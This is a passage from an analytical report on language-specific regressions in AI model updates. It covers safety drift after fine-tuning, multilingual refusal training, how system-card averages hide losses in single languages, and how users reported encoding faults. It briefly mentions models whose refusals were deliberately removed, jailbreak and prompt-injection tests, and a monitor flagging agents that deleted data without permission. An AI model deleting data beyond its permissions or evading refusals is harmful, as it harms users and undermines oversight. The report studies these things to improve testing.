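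*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) may help explain such cases. The paper examined 23 languages and found that a model's internal activations usually indicated whether a request was harmful, even in languages where the model often answered harmful requests. Strengthening this signal in Qwen2.5 7B made the model refuse more often in low-resource languages. The paper studied an existing gap between languages, not the effect of an update, but fine-tuning on harmless text may weaken the connection between the signal and refusal while leaving the signal intact.

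### How far this applies to commercial updates

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are probably much larger than any model in the study, and their developers can change all the weights instead of adding a small correction. Hawkins and colleagues also tested some larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, training them on English or Hindi examples at the gentler setting. Compliance in English rose in the Llama model, more after English training than after Hindi, and fell in the Qwen models. Although even 14 billion parameters is small, the Llama result shows that the effect is not limited to the smallest models.

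The training examples were also unlike those in a commercial update, which has a purpose and probably includes some safety training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should fine-tune a model towards a specific ability and measure that ability together with safety, because otherwise their choice of data and settings is arbitrary. This criticism applies to the main runs here, since Hawkins and colleagues used general examples and chose a strong setting so that the models would change a lot. A developer who wanted better customer service in Portuguese might have stopped training much earlier. The rise at the gentler setting partly answers this objection, although nobody measured whether the model had also become more useful.

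*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety scores can change, often substantially, when the random seed or temperature changes. Hawkins and colleagues averaged results over three seeds, which is better than using one but not enough to trust a difference of a few points between languages such as Danish and Greek.

The translation program and the judge could both have made mistakes. When native speakers checked 100 answers per language, the translation into English had kept the meaning in 99% of cases for Hindi and 94% for Portuguese, but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog. In the worst case, all the translation errors for Portuguese would have lowered the rate before training and raised it afterward. That would account for about 12 points of the 24.8-point rise in the worked example, so there would still be a rise. For Irish and Tagalog, the same worst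 case could account for a rise of 52 points. In a checked sample of the Irish training examples, 17% were also inaccurate. Hawkins and colleagues argue that even a rough translation usually makes clear whether a model has complied, which seems right for most answers. However, they did not report how often the judge was wrong in each language.

A translated test also lacks harmful requests in the wording local people would use. According to *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), earlier evidence that safety training carries over between languages relies heavily on literal translations and on languages with moderate or large amounts of text. Native speakers corrected the SORRY-Bench translations, but these still have the topics and situations of the English original.

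The results apply most directly to companies and volunteers who adapt open models for a local market. *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found that the rate of toxic output could change in hard-to-predict ways in models that members of the public had fine-tuned and shared. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites evidence that teaching a model a new language with only harmless text can weaken its safety training, and warns that projects adapting models to African languages face this risk. A team that fine-tunes a model to write better Hausa may have no reason to think that it has also changed which requests the model refuses.

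### Training refusals in twelve languages

Developers can also fine-tune a model to refuse. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether developers need to do this in every language. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from which other people had removed the refusals. The experiment shows how refusal training spreads between languages. Because the removal was deliberate, it doesn't directly show that this training repairs drift after harmless fine-tuning.

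They built a collection of harmful requests in twelve European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They trained the models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β[log(p/p₀) − log(q/q₀)])

Here p is the model's probability of writing the refusal, q is its probability of writing the harmful answer, and p₀ and q₀ are their values before training. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), and β was 0.1. At the start of training, the bracketed term is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal becomes ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the bracketed term is 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

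The test had 1,400 new requests per language. Krasnodębska and colleagues count English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. The figures are the average share of requests that got a harmful answer:

| Refusal training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
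|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, training in all twelve languages clearly worked best. After training in English alone, the model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all twelve. Some of the gain may come from the amount of data, since the English run used 2,889 examples and the twelve-language run used twelve times as many.

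In the figures from Krasnodębska and colleagues, English training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's harmful answers in low-resource languages more than the twelve-language mixture did, although they write that the mixture gave the lowest rates for both models. After any of the four kinds of training, the model still gave fewer harmful answers in those languages than Meta's original model did.

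Two other studies support training in more than one language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety training in high-resource languages alone did not carry over reliably to others. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), training in several languages improved safety nearly as much in languages outside the training set as in those within it. A developer may therefore not need examples in every language, but examples in English alone are unlikely to be enough.

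### What the refusal training cost

After refusal training, the 8-billion-parameter model often stopped answering in the language of the request. Before the training, 73.8% of its answers to harmful Slovak requests were in Slovak. The share fell to 23.4% after training in English and to 62.5% after training in all twelve languages. The twelve-language training caused a larger drop in French, from 97.9% to 22.3%, even though the training set contained as many French examples as English ones. The 70-billion-parameter model nearly always answered in the right language. The main exception was Italian after the twelve-language training, at 86.1%.

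A general exam test hardly registered any loss. After training in all twelve languages, the average score fell from 52.4 to 52.0% for the smaller model and from 73.0 to 72.7% for the larger one. Krasnodębska and colleagues also gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or making a polite request. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether the answer did what the task required. The correctness scores fell more in low-resource languages:

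| Average correctness | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 3.76 | 2.05 | 4.53 | 4.15 |
| After training in all twelve languages | 3.64 | 1.71 | 4.32 | 3.31 |

The smaller model's scores in low-resource languages could not fall as far, because they were already close to the minimum of 1. Its final score in Latvian was exactly 1.00.

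Krasnodębska and colleagues report that the smaller model's fluency also fell more in low-resource languages, but their published scores don't confirm this. The fluency and correctness scores before training are identical for all six of those languages, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The scores also show fluency rising after the twelve-language training. The size of the smaller model's losses in both fluency and correctness is therefore uncertain. For the larger model, they report that fluency mostly improved while correctness usually fell.

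A model that writes well but doesn't do the task may be refusing harmless requests. Every preferred answer in the training set was a refusal, so the models had no examples of when to help. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not count such refusals, so the lower correctness may have other causes. *How I Aligned Your Model* mixed refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests, but the first stage of training still made models refuse too much. A second stage, which used preferences between the model's own answers, removed the excess refusals in the Apertus family but only some of them in the other model families.

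Krasnodębska and colleagues had a separate model translate writing tasks from low-resource languages into English and translate the answers back. For the smaller model, this produced higher scores for both fluency and correctness than answering directly. Scores rose even with Meta's original model, so part of the weakness in those languages existed before anyone removed or retrained the refusals. The 70-billion-parameter model gained little from translation.

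## What developers' tests cover and what their averages hide

After light fine-tuning on Portuguese, Gemma 3 1B might have passed an English safety test while failing badly in Portuguese. To catch such a fault before release, a developer has to test in Portuguese and compare the result with the old version's score. Developers describe their tests in system cards and model cards, the reports they publish with new models.

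### What the cards compare

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many kinds of harm. It gives separate results for users under 18, requests that contain images, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but it does not split these safety results by language. The safety headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two related models, follow the same plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts dangerous capabilities by field, such as biology and hacking.

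Anthropic runs multilingual tests. According to a reader's summary in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports scores of 93.2% on GMMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE. GMMLU consists of English exam questions translated into dozens of languages, MILU covers Indian languages, and INCLUDE takes its questions from local exams in many countries. Readers can't tell from one score per test whether performance in Bengali has improved or declined since the previous Claude.

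| Model | Date of the card | How the developer groups results | Earlier model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Dangerous capabilities by field | GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Safety, tone and refusals, with a separate report on severe risks | Gemini 3.8 Flash or 3.1 Pro, depending on the measure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Safety by type of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol |
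| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | By test, including three multilingual ones | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on some tests |
| DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | By test, one of the twelve in Chinese | V3.1 |

Chinese developers have released newer models than Terminus, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as launched on 16 November. But DeepSeek's older card gives a Chinese score for both the updated version and the one before it. Outsiders know only from this comparison that Chinese web search may have got worse in that update.

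The result also depends on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always scored better. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3.1 Pro handled 90% of harmful Turkish requests safely, 3.8 Flash 80% and Argon 85%. Turkish users would then see a five-point improvement if they had been using 3.8 Flash, but a five-point decline if they had been using 3.1 Pro.

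When OpenAI reports a category separately, readers can see whether its score fell. OpenAI wrote that Astra performed as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better in all its safety evaluations, but in the tests with images, the score for hateful content fell by an amount that OpenAI considered too small to be statistically significant. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted when those models refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI could measure and fix a fall in Finnish in the same way if it reported Finnish separately.

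### A fall of 30 points that moves the score by 0.3

Some of OpenAI's safety tests include languages other than English. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the Production Benchmarks it used for GPT-5, which resemble difficult conversations from real use, "cover multiple languages". It also used benchmarks of that name for Astra. But a language can be in a test without noticeably affecting the score.

If each language makes up a share *w* of the test and its score changes by *d* points, then

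change in the overall score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

If Finnish makes up 1% of a 1,000-question test and an update lowers the Finnish score from 80% to 50%, the overall score falls by 0.3 points (0.01 × 30). If every other language improves by half a point, the overall score instead rises by about 0.2 points, and the developer can truthfully report an improvement. Even without those gains, nobody would investigate a 0.3-point fall, because the sampling error of a score near 80% on 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points.

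Splitting the results afterwards would not help much in this example. The test has only ten Finnish questions, of which the old version got eight right and the new one five. Three lost answers out of ten could easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 50%, a developer would need about 40 Finnish questions, and for a fall from 80 to 75% about 1,100. (This treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the versions question by question usually takes fewer.)

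Detecting rare failures takes far more data. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's programming tasks with the old and the new model and looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. An automatic monitor flagged 73 answers from the old model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 34 from Astra. If 1% of the tasks, about 540, had been in Finnish, the monitor would have flagged fewer than one of them on average at the old model's rate. Even if the rate in Finnish had doubled, there would have been too few flagged answers to detect the change.

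Giving every language the same weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a test with 14 equally weighted languages, a 30-point fall in one lowers the average by 2.1 points. If the other 13 each rise by 2.5 points, the average still goes up slightly.

Real scores show the same pattern. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind today's best models. They answered questions about very short scenarios in twelve languages. In one scenario, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered 40 times in every language.

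Nobody would call Grok-3 an update of GPT-4o, but a company can replace one with the other in its product, and its customers then experience the change as an update. These are the estimated accuracies for eight of the languages, with an average calculated from all twelve:

| Language | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 77% | 89% | +12 |
| Russian | 81% | 91% | +10 |
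| English | 82% | 91% | +9 |
| Turkish | 78% | 85% | +7 |
| Chinese | 89% | 86% | −3 |
| Catalan | 92% | 87% | −5 |
| German | 87% | 82% | −5 |
| Greek | 72% | 66% | −6 |
| Average of all twelve | 81.4% | 83.2% | +1.8 |

A company that looked only at the average or the English score would switch. Its Greek customers would then get a model that misunderstands about a third of such questions, up from a little over a quarter.

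The average also hides how unequal the scores were across languages to begin with. GPT-4o's scores in the eleven other languages range from 59% in Japanese to 94% in Spanish, but they average 81%, almost the same as its 82% in English.

English was not the best language for any of the three models. A language's similarity to Spanish predicted its score better than its similarity to English did, and GPT-4o did slightly better in languages less similar to English. Moskvina and colleagues didn't study updates, but their results make it hard to defend using English as a stand-in for other languages. A developer can't assume that English will score highest, or that other languages' scores will stay a fixed distance from it.

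### Tests built from the old model's mistakes

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This leaves room to measure progress, but it is a poor way to find regressions because it leaves out the cases those models handled well.

An extreme example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the old model handles 95 out of 100 Finnish requests well. The new model fixes four of the five failures but mishandles ten of the requests the old one handled well.

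| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The five requests that the old model failed | 0% | 80% |
| All 100 requests | 95% | 89% |

The first test shows a large improvement and the second shows a regression. OpenAI's benchmarks are surely less one-sided than these. The company also does what it calls regression testing, repeating jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds to make sure they no longer work. This protects repairs the company has already made, but not ordinary good behaviour that nobody has had reason to record as a problem.

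Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. OpenAI announced with GPT-5 that it planned to stop publishing results from an older safety test set, because nearly perfect scores no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. For Astra, it dropped two tests of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, one of them on search and function calling, for much the same reason. A test that is too easy to show progress can still reveal a sudden loss. If five versions of a model each refused 99% of a set of harmful Hindi requests and the sixth refuses 80%, something has clearly broken. OpenAI may well keep running its old tests internally, but outsiders no longer see the results.

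### What an exam score leaves out

If a developer published separate scores for every language, for both versions of a model, on a test like GMMLU, the scores would reveal a loss of knowledge in Finnish. They would still miss most of the faults described in the earlier sections, because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to choose an answer.

In a multiple-choice test, the model answers with A, B, C or D, which are plain ASCII letters. The fault that replaced ı with 谋 in Gemini's Turkish would not have changed them. Broken letters, misspellings and stray foreign words can appear only in text that the model writes. A model that reasons at length before it answers may produce plenty of damaged text, but the scoring program checks only the final letter.

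Exam scores can also stay level while a model becomes less useful. The refusal training by Krasnodębska and colleagues hardly changed the larger Llama's exam average, but the model became clearly worse at ordinary writing tasks in low-resource languages. In Cohere's study of quantization, Japanese readers noticed a loss that had barely shown up in automatic tests.

Translated tests have a different problem. A question about American law is still about American law when translated into Finnish, and a model can learn the answer from English text. If an update made a model worse at answering questions about Finnish sick pay, a translated test would probably not detect it. Tests that use local exams, such as INCLUDE, are better at measuring local knowledge, though they are still multiple-choice.

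The translations can contain errors, as Hawkins and colleagues found in their Irish training examples. When a model does badly on translated questions, the developer has to find out whether the model or the question is at fault. The best way is to have native speakers take the same test. Moskvina and colleagues adapted an English test into eleven other languages, and native speakers scored 94 to 98% in every language. In Japanese they scored 98%, while the three models scored between 51 and 59%, so bad Japanese in the questions can't explain the models' low scores.

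Developers normally send test questions to a model as plain chat, but several of the faults appeared only when a program called the model. Xiao's accented letters failed in JSON mode but hardly ever outside it, so a multilingual exam in plain chat would have missed this fault in GPT-4o. Users reported that GPT-4 Turbo produced wrong Chinese characters in function calls. GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE contain no function calls, so they could not have detected either fault.

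### Model judges

Tests of writing avoid the limits of multiple choice, but someone has to grade the answers. People are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. That model may understand some languages less well than others. GPT-4o scored 59% on short scenarios in Japanese and 94% on the same scenarios in Spanish, which suggests it may be a less reliable judge of Japanese. Newer models are probably better, and grading is a different task, but a developer would have to check how well the judge grades in each language.

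A weak judge makes a regression look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge recognizes a share *s* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true share of harmful answers is *p*, the judge reports

reported rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

When *p* rises, the reported rate rises by only (s − f) times as much. The next table uses invented figures for an update that doubles the true rate of harmful answers in both languages.

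| Language | *s* | *f* | True rate | Reported rate | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 5% | 10% → 20% | 14% → 23% | 9 points |
| Finnish | 60% | 10% | 10% → 20% | 15% → 20% | 5 points |

If the developer blocks any update that raises the rate by more than seven points, it will block this one because of English but let through an update that does the same damage only in Finnish. Testing more Finnish answers would not help, because the error comes from the judge, not the sample size.

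Some researchers first translate the answers into English, where the judge is strongest. The test then also depends on the translation program, which was much less reliable for Irish and Tagalog than for Hindi in the checks by Hawkins and colleagues. Translating also hides some of the damage that a test should find, because a good translation program will often turn a misspelt Urdu word into the correct English one before the judge sees it.

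Scoring rules may also favor some languages over others. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI corrects for length by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same for every 500 below. An English answer of 3,000 characters would lose about 6 points. A Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter, so the same advice in Chinese might take 1,000 characters and gain about 6 points. The effect mostly cancels out when a developer compares two versions of a model in one language, but it would distort a comparison between English and Chinese.

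### Cost, and what rising scores mean

Developers have good reason not to test everything in every language. Suppose three native speakers each compare 500 pairs of answers from the old and new versions of a model. At five minutes per pair, this takes 125 hours for one language and 1,750 hours for 14. Developers would have to repeat the work for every update, and updates come quickly. TecAdmin counts eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November 2026.

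Qualified people are also hard to find in many languages. OpenAI brought in outside researchers and language facilitators to help develop its tests of GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. Raters for safety tests need to know the language, its slang and the local laws, and be willing to read harmful material for hours.

Automatic tests cost much less, but they need upkeep too. OpenAI set up Astra's evaluation wrongly on HealthBench, one of its most prominent tests, and corrected the scores on 22 September, 19 days after publishing them. A similar mistake in a Finnish test that few people look at might go uncorrected for much longer.

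The developers' best argument is that their models have become better in other languages. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had improved at reading comprehension and reasoning in African languages and had narrowed the gap to English. Claude scored above 90% on three multilingual tests, which would be unlikely if Anthropic had worked only on English. Someone who writes in Swahili is almost certainly better off with a current model than with one from 2023. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably argue that training better models helps that person more than checking every update.

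This long-term rise can include updates that made a model worse. If a model scores 60, 72, 68 and 80% in Swahili over four versions, it gains 20 points overall, but people who relied on the second version have a worse model from the third until the fourth is released. The average can also rise while performance on particular material falls. GPT-4o was generally better than GPT-4 in languages other than English, but it handled long Chinese phrases worse.

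Readers can't easily reconstruct such a series from the published cards. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and test sets change. It therefore retests the older models for each new card. This is the right way to compare two models, but OpenAI notes that the comparison values may come from versions of the older models updated since their release.

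This can hide a regression completely. Suppose a model scores 80% in Finnish at launch, an update months later lowers this to 70% without anyone noticing, and the next model scores 75%. The new card would show a five-point gain, even though the new model scores five points lower than the first did at launch. Changes to the servers may not come with a card. The configuration that put Thai words into Claude's answers in August 2025 reached Opus 4.1 after its release, when its launch tests were already over.

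## How users reported the faults and how long repair took

Developers often learn from users about faults that their tests missed or that entered the system after testing. The table gives the dates for seven faults. One of them, the routing error that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, is useful for comparison because it made English answers worse for a month. The repair column shows the number of days from the start of the fault to its repair.

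| Fault | Introduced | First public report found | Developer's acknowledgement | Repair | Could an English speaker see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, wrong or missing letters | 6 November 2023 | 7 November 2023 | By 2 December 2023 | 25 January 2024 (80 days) | Rarely, for example in emoji |
| ChatGPT, nonsense | 20 February 2024 | 20 February 2024 | 20 February 2024 | 21 February 2024 (1 day) | Yes |
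| GPT-4.1, extra zeros in letter codes | April 2025 or earlier | Undated, after the release | None found | None announced; still present in GPT-5.2, according to Xiao in June 2026 | Sometimes, in curly apostrophes |
| Claude, routing error | 5 August 2025 | Early August 2025 | By 9 September 2025 | 4 to 18 September 2025 (30 to 44 days) | Yes, but only as worse answers |
| DeepSeek V3.1, stray 极 | 21 August 2025 | Undated | 22 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 (32 days) | Yes |
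| Claude, Thai and Chinese characters | 25 August 2025 | None found | Probably 29 August 2025; in detail on 17 September | 2 September 2025 (8 days) | Yes |
| Gemini, Chinese characters in Turkish | Around December 2025 | By 17 January 2026 | None found | None found | Rarely, in curly apostrophes |

The dates of first reports are the least certain. In *1106 tool use, function parameters encounter Chinese garbled characters*, _j (2023) told another user on 2 December that OpenAI had acknowledged the GPT-4 Turbo problem. The same page links to the earliest dated report, a topic posted on 7 November that got no replies.

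Anthropic described the Thai characters publicly 15 days after it finished removing the configuration that caused them. Its 9 September notice listed two other faults but not this one.

The 32-day figure for DeepSeek starts from the release of V3.1. If R1-0528, which DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025, already had the same fault, the fault lasted 117 days.

A repair also takes time to reach everyone. Microsoft planned to start moving its Azure customers from the faulty GPT-4 preview to the repaired version two weeks after the repaired version launched, and to finish within another week. The programmer in *Deepseek3.1 bugs* was still waiting for Cursor to adopt the repaired model. OpenAI customers who requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" without a version number never received the fault, because they were still getting the June version in January and OpenAI planned to move them straight to the repaired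 one.

### Does visibility in English speed up repair?

Developers took at most 44 days to repair each of the four faults that English speakers could easily see. Of the other three, one took 80 days and two have no announced repair. If visibility made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that these three would be the slowest of the seven to be repaired. But this calculation is valid only if the seven are a fair sample, and they are just the faults that somebody happened to document.

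The type of fault also affects how long a repair takes. Engineers can undo a server setting in hours, while a fault in the weights may need more training and a new release. Sorting the seven by their probable cause leaves very few in each group:

| Probable cause | Easy to see in English | Mostly in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | ChatGPT, 1 day; Claude's foreign characters, 8 days; Claude's routing error, 30 to 44 days | GPT-4.1 and Gemini, no announced repair |
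| Model weights | DeepSeek V3.1, 32 days | GPT-4 Turbo, 80 days |

The first row gives the idea some support. If server software caused the faults in GPT-4.1 and Gemini, OpenAI and Google could probably have repaired them without training a new model. But neither company has confirmed the cause, and Google may have repaired Gemini without announcing it. The second row compares one fault at DeepSeek with one at OpenAI, so the difference could come from their release schedules or from how hard each fault was to remove.

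OpenAI's release of January 2024 is evidence against the idea that faults take longer to repair when English speakers can't see them. According to OpenAI, the new GPT-4 Turbo was also meant to reduce "laziness", the previous version's habit of leaving tasks unfinished. English speakers could see that problem, yet they had to wait for the same release as people who had been getting broken Portuguese. Repairs may have to wait for the next model, whatever language the fault affects.

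How quickly a fault is fixed may depend more on how strange the output looks than on whether it is in English. The routing error made English answers worse, yet Anthropic took 30 days to deploy the first fix. The error initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A Thai word in an English sentence is much harder to mistake for an ordinary weak answer. But Anthropic doesn't say whether complaints about such words led it to the faulty configuration.

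A user reported the fault in GPT-4 Turbo within a day of the release, and at least 54 of the 80 days of delay came after OpenAI had acknowledged it. Faster detection would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI had also started the repair sooner.

Both tables omit faults that nobody reported. One fault nearly went unnoticed: a May 2024 report of a problem with non-English output from a later version of GPT-4 Turbo, which appears in a list of topics beside a post by 267626850905yi. The topic drew 434 views and no replies, so it is hard to say whether the fault was new. If such faults went unrepaired for months, the real gap between English and other languages is larger than the table shows. But developers may have repaired some faults in other languages before any user complained, which would make the gap smaller.

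### How OpenAI received the reports of 2023

The programmer who opened *Gpt-4-1106-preview messes up function call parameters encoding* had already reported the fault once, with a sample request and response, but that post was "marked as SPAM (???)" without explanation. An automatic filter may mistake strings of broken characters for spam, in which case reports containing the best evidence of an encoding fault would be the most likely to be filtered out.

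The second report got a response from OpenAI's staff, who said they could reproduce the problem and were investigating. They later announced that a fix had gone out that day, then that they were looking into additional issues, and then that another fix would arrive in the middle of the following week.

In that last message, staff argued that most JSON libraries would already handle the output. They added that if an application still had trouble, there might be "other factors at play". This advice would send programmers back to check their own code, though no library could correct a wrong Chinese character.

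The misunderstanding may have arisen because the staff who read the reports did not know the languages. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't said who handled the reports. Anyone can see that \u68a8 is an escape sequence, but they would have to know the singer's name to see that it stands for the wrong character. Staff had recognized the distinction by the time they released the fix for escape sequences, when they wrote that they "can't provide a timeline" for the incorrect characters.

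Contradictory user reports probably made the repair harder. The original reporter wrote that the bug was gone, then found that the test had used the older gpt-4 by mistake. Later, one user estimated that about 60% of answers now had the correct encoding, and another saw improvement in GPT-3.5 but not for Turkish.

OpenAI had put a warning about the fault in its documentation. After the fix for escape sequences, users noticed that the warning was gone, and zzh1996 asked OpenAI to restore it. With such a warning, programmers who encounter the fault can stop looking for a mistake of their own.

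When accented letters began to arrive garbled on 1 December, a French-speaking user asked in the same thread whether OpenAI had tested the fix at all. The user suggested asking the model for a random French word with an accent, a test that would have taken seconds. Another user reported that 70 to 80% of function calls to GPT-3.5 now ended in a server error and that OpenAI still charged for them, but didn't know whether the encoding problem was the cause.

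Staff called the garbled text a known bug in a second thread, where 267626850905yi posted. They wrote that a fix was on its way and that users would have to identify and handle the problem themselves until then. A user from the first thread objected that they couldn't do this where the model had corrupted the text. Another found that handling the problem themselves worked for GPT-3.5 but was hard for the GPT-4 preview, which was leaving letters out.

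By late January customers were asking for compensation. In the first thread, a customer whose company spent thousands of dollars a month on the service asked for "a commercial gesture", and nine people liked the post. The same customer soon reported that the new model worked, but still wanted compensation. Someone else asked for an explanation.

OpenAI's overall usage figures gave little sign of trouble. When it released the repaired model, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of requests from its GPT-4 customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo. Lower prices and room for longer texts were good reasons to switch, and most of these requests may never have involved a function call in another language.

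### Where a complaint can get lost

The companies' accounts of these faults contain no figures on users, feedback or support requests by language. Anthropic breaks down the routing error by product and platform. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one misrouted message, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected on Amazon's platform peaked at 0.18%. OpenAI reported the ChatGPT fault on a status page whose availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types. Complaints could plausibly get lost in the ways described below, and the forum threads contain examples of some, but these sources don't show how common any of them is.

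A user may blame their own software. The programmer who opened the thread *GPT 4.1 Character Encoding Issues?* first assumed the problem was "on my end somehow". Before posting, they had checked the logs, upgraded OpenAI's programming library and tried to correct the model with instructions. After another user confirmed the fault, the programmer admitted having had "severe doubts" because there seemed to be no other reports online.

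A fault can stay hidden for some time if everyone waits to find somebody else's report before posting their own. The second user in the thread had also searched for reports and been surprised to find none. Both users had created their forum accounts that day. They later wondered whether so few people had complained because structured output in languages other than English was rare, or because only German letters triggered the error. The second user then showed that Swedish and Spanish had the same problem.

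A user who suspects the model may be unable to prove that it is at fault. The programmer could not post any of the damaged German documents, probably because they were business papers. Anthropic's privacy rules make its engineers more dependent on answers that users submit as feedback. Anthropic asks people to press the thumbs-down button or use the /bug command in Claude Code. If Thai users press that button less often than English speakers, Anthropic will have fewer damaged Thai answers to examine as well as fewer complaints.

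Other users may notice the damage and accept it. One person in the GPT-4.1 thread had told the model not to use escape sequences but still occasionally found a letter with an umlaut missing, and compared this to the small typos that models make anyway. The same user believed that OpenAI never changed a dated model after release and that such a fault was hard to train out of a model, and so had little reason to keep asking for a repair.

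Many people never deal with the model's developer. The Chinese speakers who used zzh1996's search chatbot would have complained to zzh1996, who happened to know how to write a test program and describe the results in English. A shop assistant in Istanbul who sees garbled text in a stock-keeping application will probably call the company that sold the application. If that company switches to another model, the model's developer loses a customer and may not learn why.

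Language can also be a barrier to reporting faults. People wrote to OpenAI's forum about broken Portuguese, Polish, Turkish and Korean, but they wrote in English. The threads can't show how many others gave up because they found no one writing in their language. In *Support of unicode in gpt4-1106-preview*, a user with Korean text asked another participant to report the problem. DeepSeek received complaints in two languages. Of twelve discussions about V3.1 in a list on Hugging Face, four have Chinese titles, including one about garbled output and one about errors in Chinese tables. DeepSeek still took a month to release its repair.

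The Korean user worked around the fault by converting all Korean text to Latin letters. Others asked the model to write "AA" for å, or paid for a second request in which another model corrected the text. A team working in Finnish, Swedish and German reported that a small GPT-4.1 model could repair about 95% of the damage done by the large one. These sensible methods make the fault harder for OpenAI to see, because the Korean user's requests would no longer look Korean in its records, and each extra correction would count as more use of its models.

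Reports that do arrive may be scattered. At least nine threads on OpenAI's forum seem to concern the faults of late 2023. They appear under headings such as "Bugs" and "API", with the labels "gpt-4", "1106" or "gpt-4-turbo". No thread in the lists beside the posts by _j and 267626850905yi is labelled with a language, so a staff member checking whether Korean had got worse would have had to read the posts. The reports from GPT-4.1 users were less scattered, and their thread had 30 posts and about 5,000 views by 3 December 2025. Moderators had passed the first reports on to OpenAI, but none of the first 20 posts contains an answer from its staff.

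Finally, the reports may be too few to stand out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 Finnish users receive damaged text in one day. Half of them notice it, a quarter of those blame the model, and 4% of those send a complaint:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 5 complaints

If the developer normally receives 1,000 complaints a day in all languages, chance makes that number vary by about 32 either way, so nobody will notice five more. The same fault affecting 100,000 English speakers would produce 500 extra complaints and be obvious the same day, even if English speakers were no quicker to complain.

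The five Finnish complaints would also be obvious if the developer counted them separately. At the normal rate of one Finnish complaint every two days, five or more would arrive on the same day by chance about once in 16 years.

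## What monitoring by language would have to cover

A developer who counts Finnish complaints separately can notice five of them in one day. Tests in Finnish can find some faults before any user sees them. These tests range from a few minutes of computer time to several days of people's work. A developer would run them before a release, roughly from quickest to slowest, and then keep monitoring the live service.

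### Known text in every output mode

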